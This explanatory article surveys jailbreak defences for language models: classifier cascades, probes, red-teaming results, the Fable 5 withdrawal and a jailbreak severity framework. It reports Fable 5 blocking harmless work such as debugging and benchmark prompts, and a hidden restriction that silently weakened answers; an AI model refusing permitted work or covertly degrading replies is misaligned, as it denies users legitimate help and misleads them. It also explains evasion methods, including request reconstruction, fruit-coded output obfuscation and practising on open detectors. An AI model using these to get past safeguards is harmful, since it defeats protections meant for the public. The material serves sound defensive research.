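Unlimited queries are also unrealistic for many services. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varied the number of attempts allowed per harmful request from 10 to 100 and found that a low limit protected stronger models considerably but weaker ones very little. A limit therefore helps most when the defence already stops most attempts.

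An operator can also monitor accounts and ban those that set off repeated alarms. Suppose the film service's detector stops 99% of attacks and the service bans an account after five alarms. An attacker then has about a 5% chance of success per account and needs about 60 accounts for a 95% chance, which costs more than sending 300 messages from one account. But if the detector has a false-positive rate of 2%, someone who sends 300 harmless messages sets off six alarms on average and has about a 70% chance of being banned. The service would therefore have to review accounts before banning them, or count only alarms that occur close together.

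An attacker can avoid limits and bans by practising elsewhere. Of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, only Model Armor is proprietary. An attacker can run an open detector where the operator sees none of the failed attempts, then send only messages that have passed it. The operator's own model may still refuse them, but strings that GCG optimises on an open model can also work on closed ones.

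## What do companies deploy, and how has it held up?

A determined attacker can get past almost any single detector, so companies that run large models combine several layers of defence. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in the model and in the system around it. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

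| Layer | How it responds to a user | What stays fixed until an update |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model takes the conversation into account | The model's weights |
| Input and output classifiers | They score messages and replies, sometimes in context | Their weights and thresholds |
| Account monitoring | Alarms add up across a user's conversations | The rules for raising an alarm or banning a user |
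| Patches after reports | Staff change one of the other layers | Everything, until someone notices an attack |

Assistants that can act on a user's behalf need further limits. Kumari reports that Microsoft recommends human approval for sensitive tasks and that OpenAI's activation classifiers can also block an assistant from using tools.

### Training a classifier from a written constitution

Anthropic has published detailed results for one of these layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which starts from a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not produce. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most restricted group in the chemical weapons treaty. The developers use the constitution to generate many harmless and harmful examples, then train classifiers on them.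 To cover a new threat, they edit the constitution, generate more examples and retrain. An edit takes effect only after retraining, whereas RSafe and Shieldstral read the current policy along with each message.

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But it raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, also found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden requests.

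Further tests revealed two ways to exploit the separation between the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its reply. For example, a user could assign a fruit to each suspect in a thriller and ask the film assistant which fruit stands for the culprit. A classifier that sees only the reply, "The pear", cannot detect that it reveals the ending.

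These disguises also make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

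They then replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation. If a reply mentioned "the pear", the classifier's input would also include the message that assigned the fruits. The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair.

### How a cascade reduces the cost

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is:

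cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of exchanges that the system escalates. Suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges a day and the expensive classifier costs one cent per exchange.

| Design | Screening | Expensive classifier | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier on everything | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
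| Small classifier at a third of the cost, 10% escalated | $333 | $100 | $433 |
| Probe at almost no cost, 5.5% escalated | About $0 | $55 | $55 |

The relative costs and escalation rates in this example are close to those of the systems Cunningham and colleagues built. With the small classifier, screening accounts for most of the cost, so a cheaper screen saves more than escalating fewer exchanges. Replacing that classifier with a probe makes the cascade about eight times cheaper, both in this example and in the researchers' measurements. Their full saving over the exchange classifier was about 40-fold because they also switched to newer models and ran them more efficiently.

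A false alarm from the screen uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so developers can set the screen's threshold low. However, attacks that the screen misses never reach the more compute-intensive classifier. If the screen escalates 90% of attacks and the second classifier catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 81% of all attacks.

The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already produces. It has to score a reply before the model has finished it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies might begin with the same harmless paragraph about suspense, and only one might go on to name the killer. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the shared opening hardly counts.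 They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers), the combination let fewer attacks through than either part alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That does not hold for every probe, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's search moved one probe's scores into the harmless range.

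### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming measured

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They rebuilt the 2025 design for the comparison and set its compute use at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production queries refused |
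|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with small classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The system ran in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic describes the figure as the share of harmless queries refused, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it may include some real attacks. Since attacks are rare, many of the refusals could still be false alarms.

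Anthropic reports that the final version's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. It is only about a third lower than the rebuilt 2025 design's, and the cascade with the small classifier refused fewer queries than the final version. The probe's main advantage is therefore that it needs little compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. To count as a universal jailbreak, a single method had to get answers to all eight questions. Language models graded each answer against a list of details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. No method got all eight answers, although one got more than five after 30 hours of work.

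The criterion leaves out attackers who need only one answer, or who use a different method for each question. It also leaves out answers with slightly less than half the detail, which an expert might be able to complete. The test did not cover other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

A system can also withstand one group of attackers and fail against another. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade with the small classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

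The number of vulnerabilities is too small to rank the systems reliably. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, but with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of Mythos 5, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. Classifiers were meant to prevent users from accessing the dangerous skills. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker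 claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release, but that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled the models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards.

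Techzine reports that Amazon found the bypass by presenting a security exercise as a request to repair code, reportedly with just the prompt "fix this code". Like the screenwriter message, this prompt could come from an honest user. To fix a security flaw, the model has to find it, and an attacker can use the same information to break in.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In its announcement of the model's return, Anthropic (2026) argued that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Other models it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but said it knew very little about the specifics. The government evidently considered the risk serious enough to restrict access, but did not explain why in its order. The comparison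 with other models is good evidence that this demonstration gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about what else they could have obtained by disguising requests as repairs.

Fable 5 returned after about three weeks with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not cover attacks disguised in other ways. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

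Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends its classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some harmless ones, such as debugging. A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same message, so a classifier can't tell them apart from the message alone. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such requests until it can better limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

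Users had complained about excessive blocking even before the withdrawal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

With a visible fallback, users at least know that they are getting a different model. At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that weakened some answers without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. A hidden restriction can deceive honest users, as can misleading replies meant for suspected attackers.

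### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how to measure severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for attacks that unlock cybersecurity capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the framework's four scores from 0 to 3 as follows.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
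|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

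The overall rating, from low to critical, combines severity (capability gain and scope) with likelihood (ease of deployment and discovery). Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating.

What counts as a capability gain of 0 changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's own similar draft from July illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find it then, a jailbreak that enabled a model to do so would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

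The "fix this code" technique would probably score high for ease of deployment and discovery, since the prompt is short and the press has published it. If Anthropic is right that older models could do the same work, the capability gain is 0 and the overall rating stays low. If the government had evidence of a larger gain, the rating could be much higher. The framework would not settle the disagreement by itself, but it would identify a question both sides could test by giving other models the same task.

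A developer could use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and which to leave to ordinary procedures, such as enforcing its terms of use. But the four scores do not measure how many harmless requests a fix would block, so the developer would still have to decide how many to accept. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet and is taking comments until 21 December. Techzine had already criticised Anthropic's draft, arguing that a company could gain an advantage by writing rules for its competitors.

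### How other developers' safeguards compare

OpenAI also uses a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its low-compute classifier screens for dangerous topics, such as biology, whereas theirs screens for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter may catch an unfamiliar jailbreak if the subject is still recognisable, but it also escalates ordinary biology questions.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models under the same conditions (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented attack techniques and 500 combinations guided by experts on each model in five areas, including biological weapons and cybersecurity. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

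| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expert guidance made a large difference. The guided search produced 385 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 231 of those on Gemini, although it tried only half as many combinations as the random search. FAR.AI had red-teamed earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may already have defended Fable 5 against some of these techniques.

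FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The jailbreak count also does not measure how many harmless requests each model refuses, which matters especially for Fable 5 because of its wide safety margin.

Some attacks still succeed against newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 13% chance of at least one success against Astra and about a 44% chance against Neon. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker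 Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

The same article reports that models whose weights anyone can download were generally easier to manipulate. A company that runs such a model itself gets the model's trained refusals but has to add its own classifiers and account monitoring.
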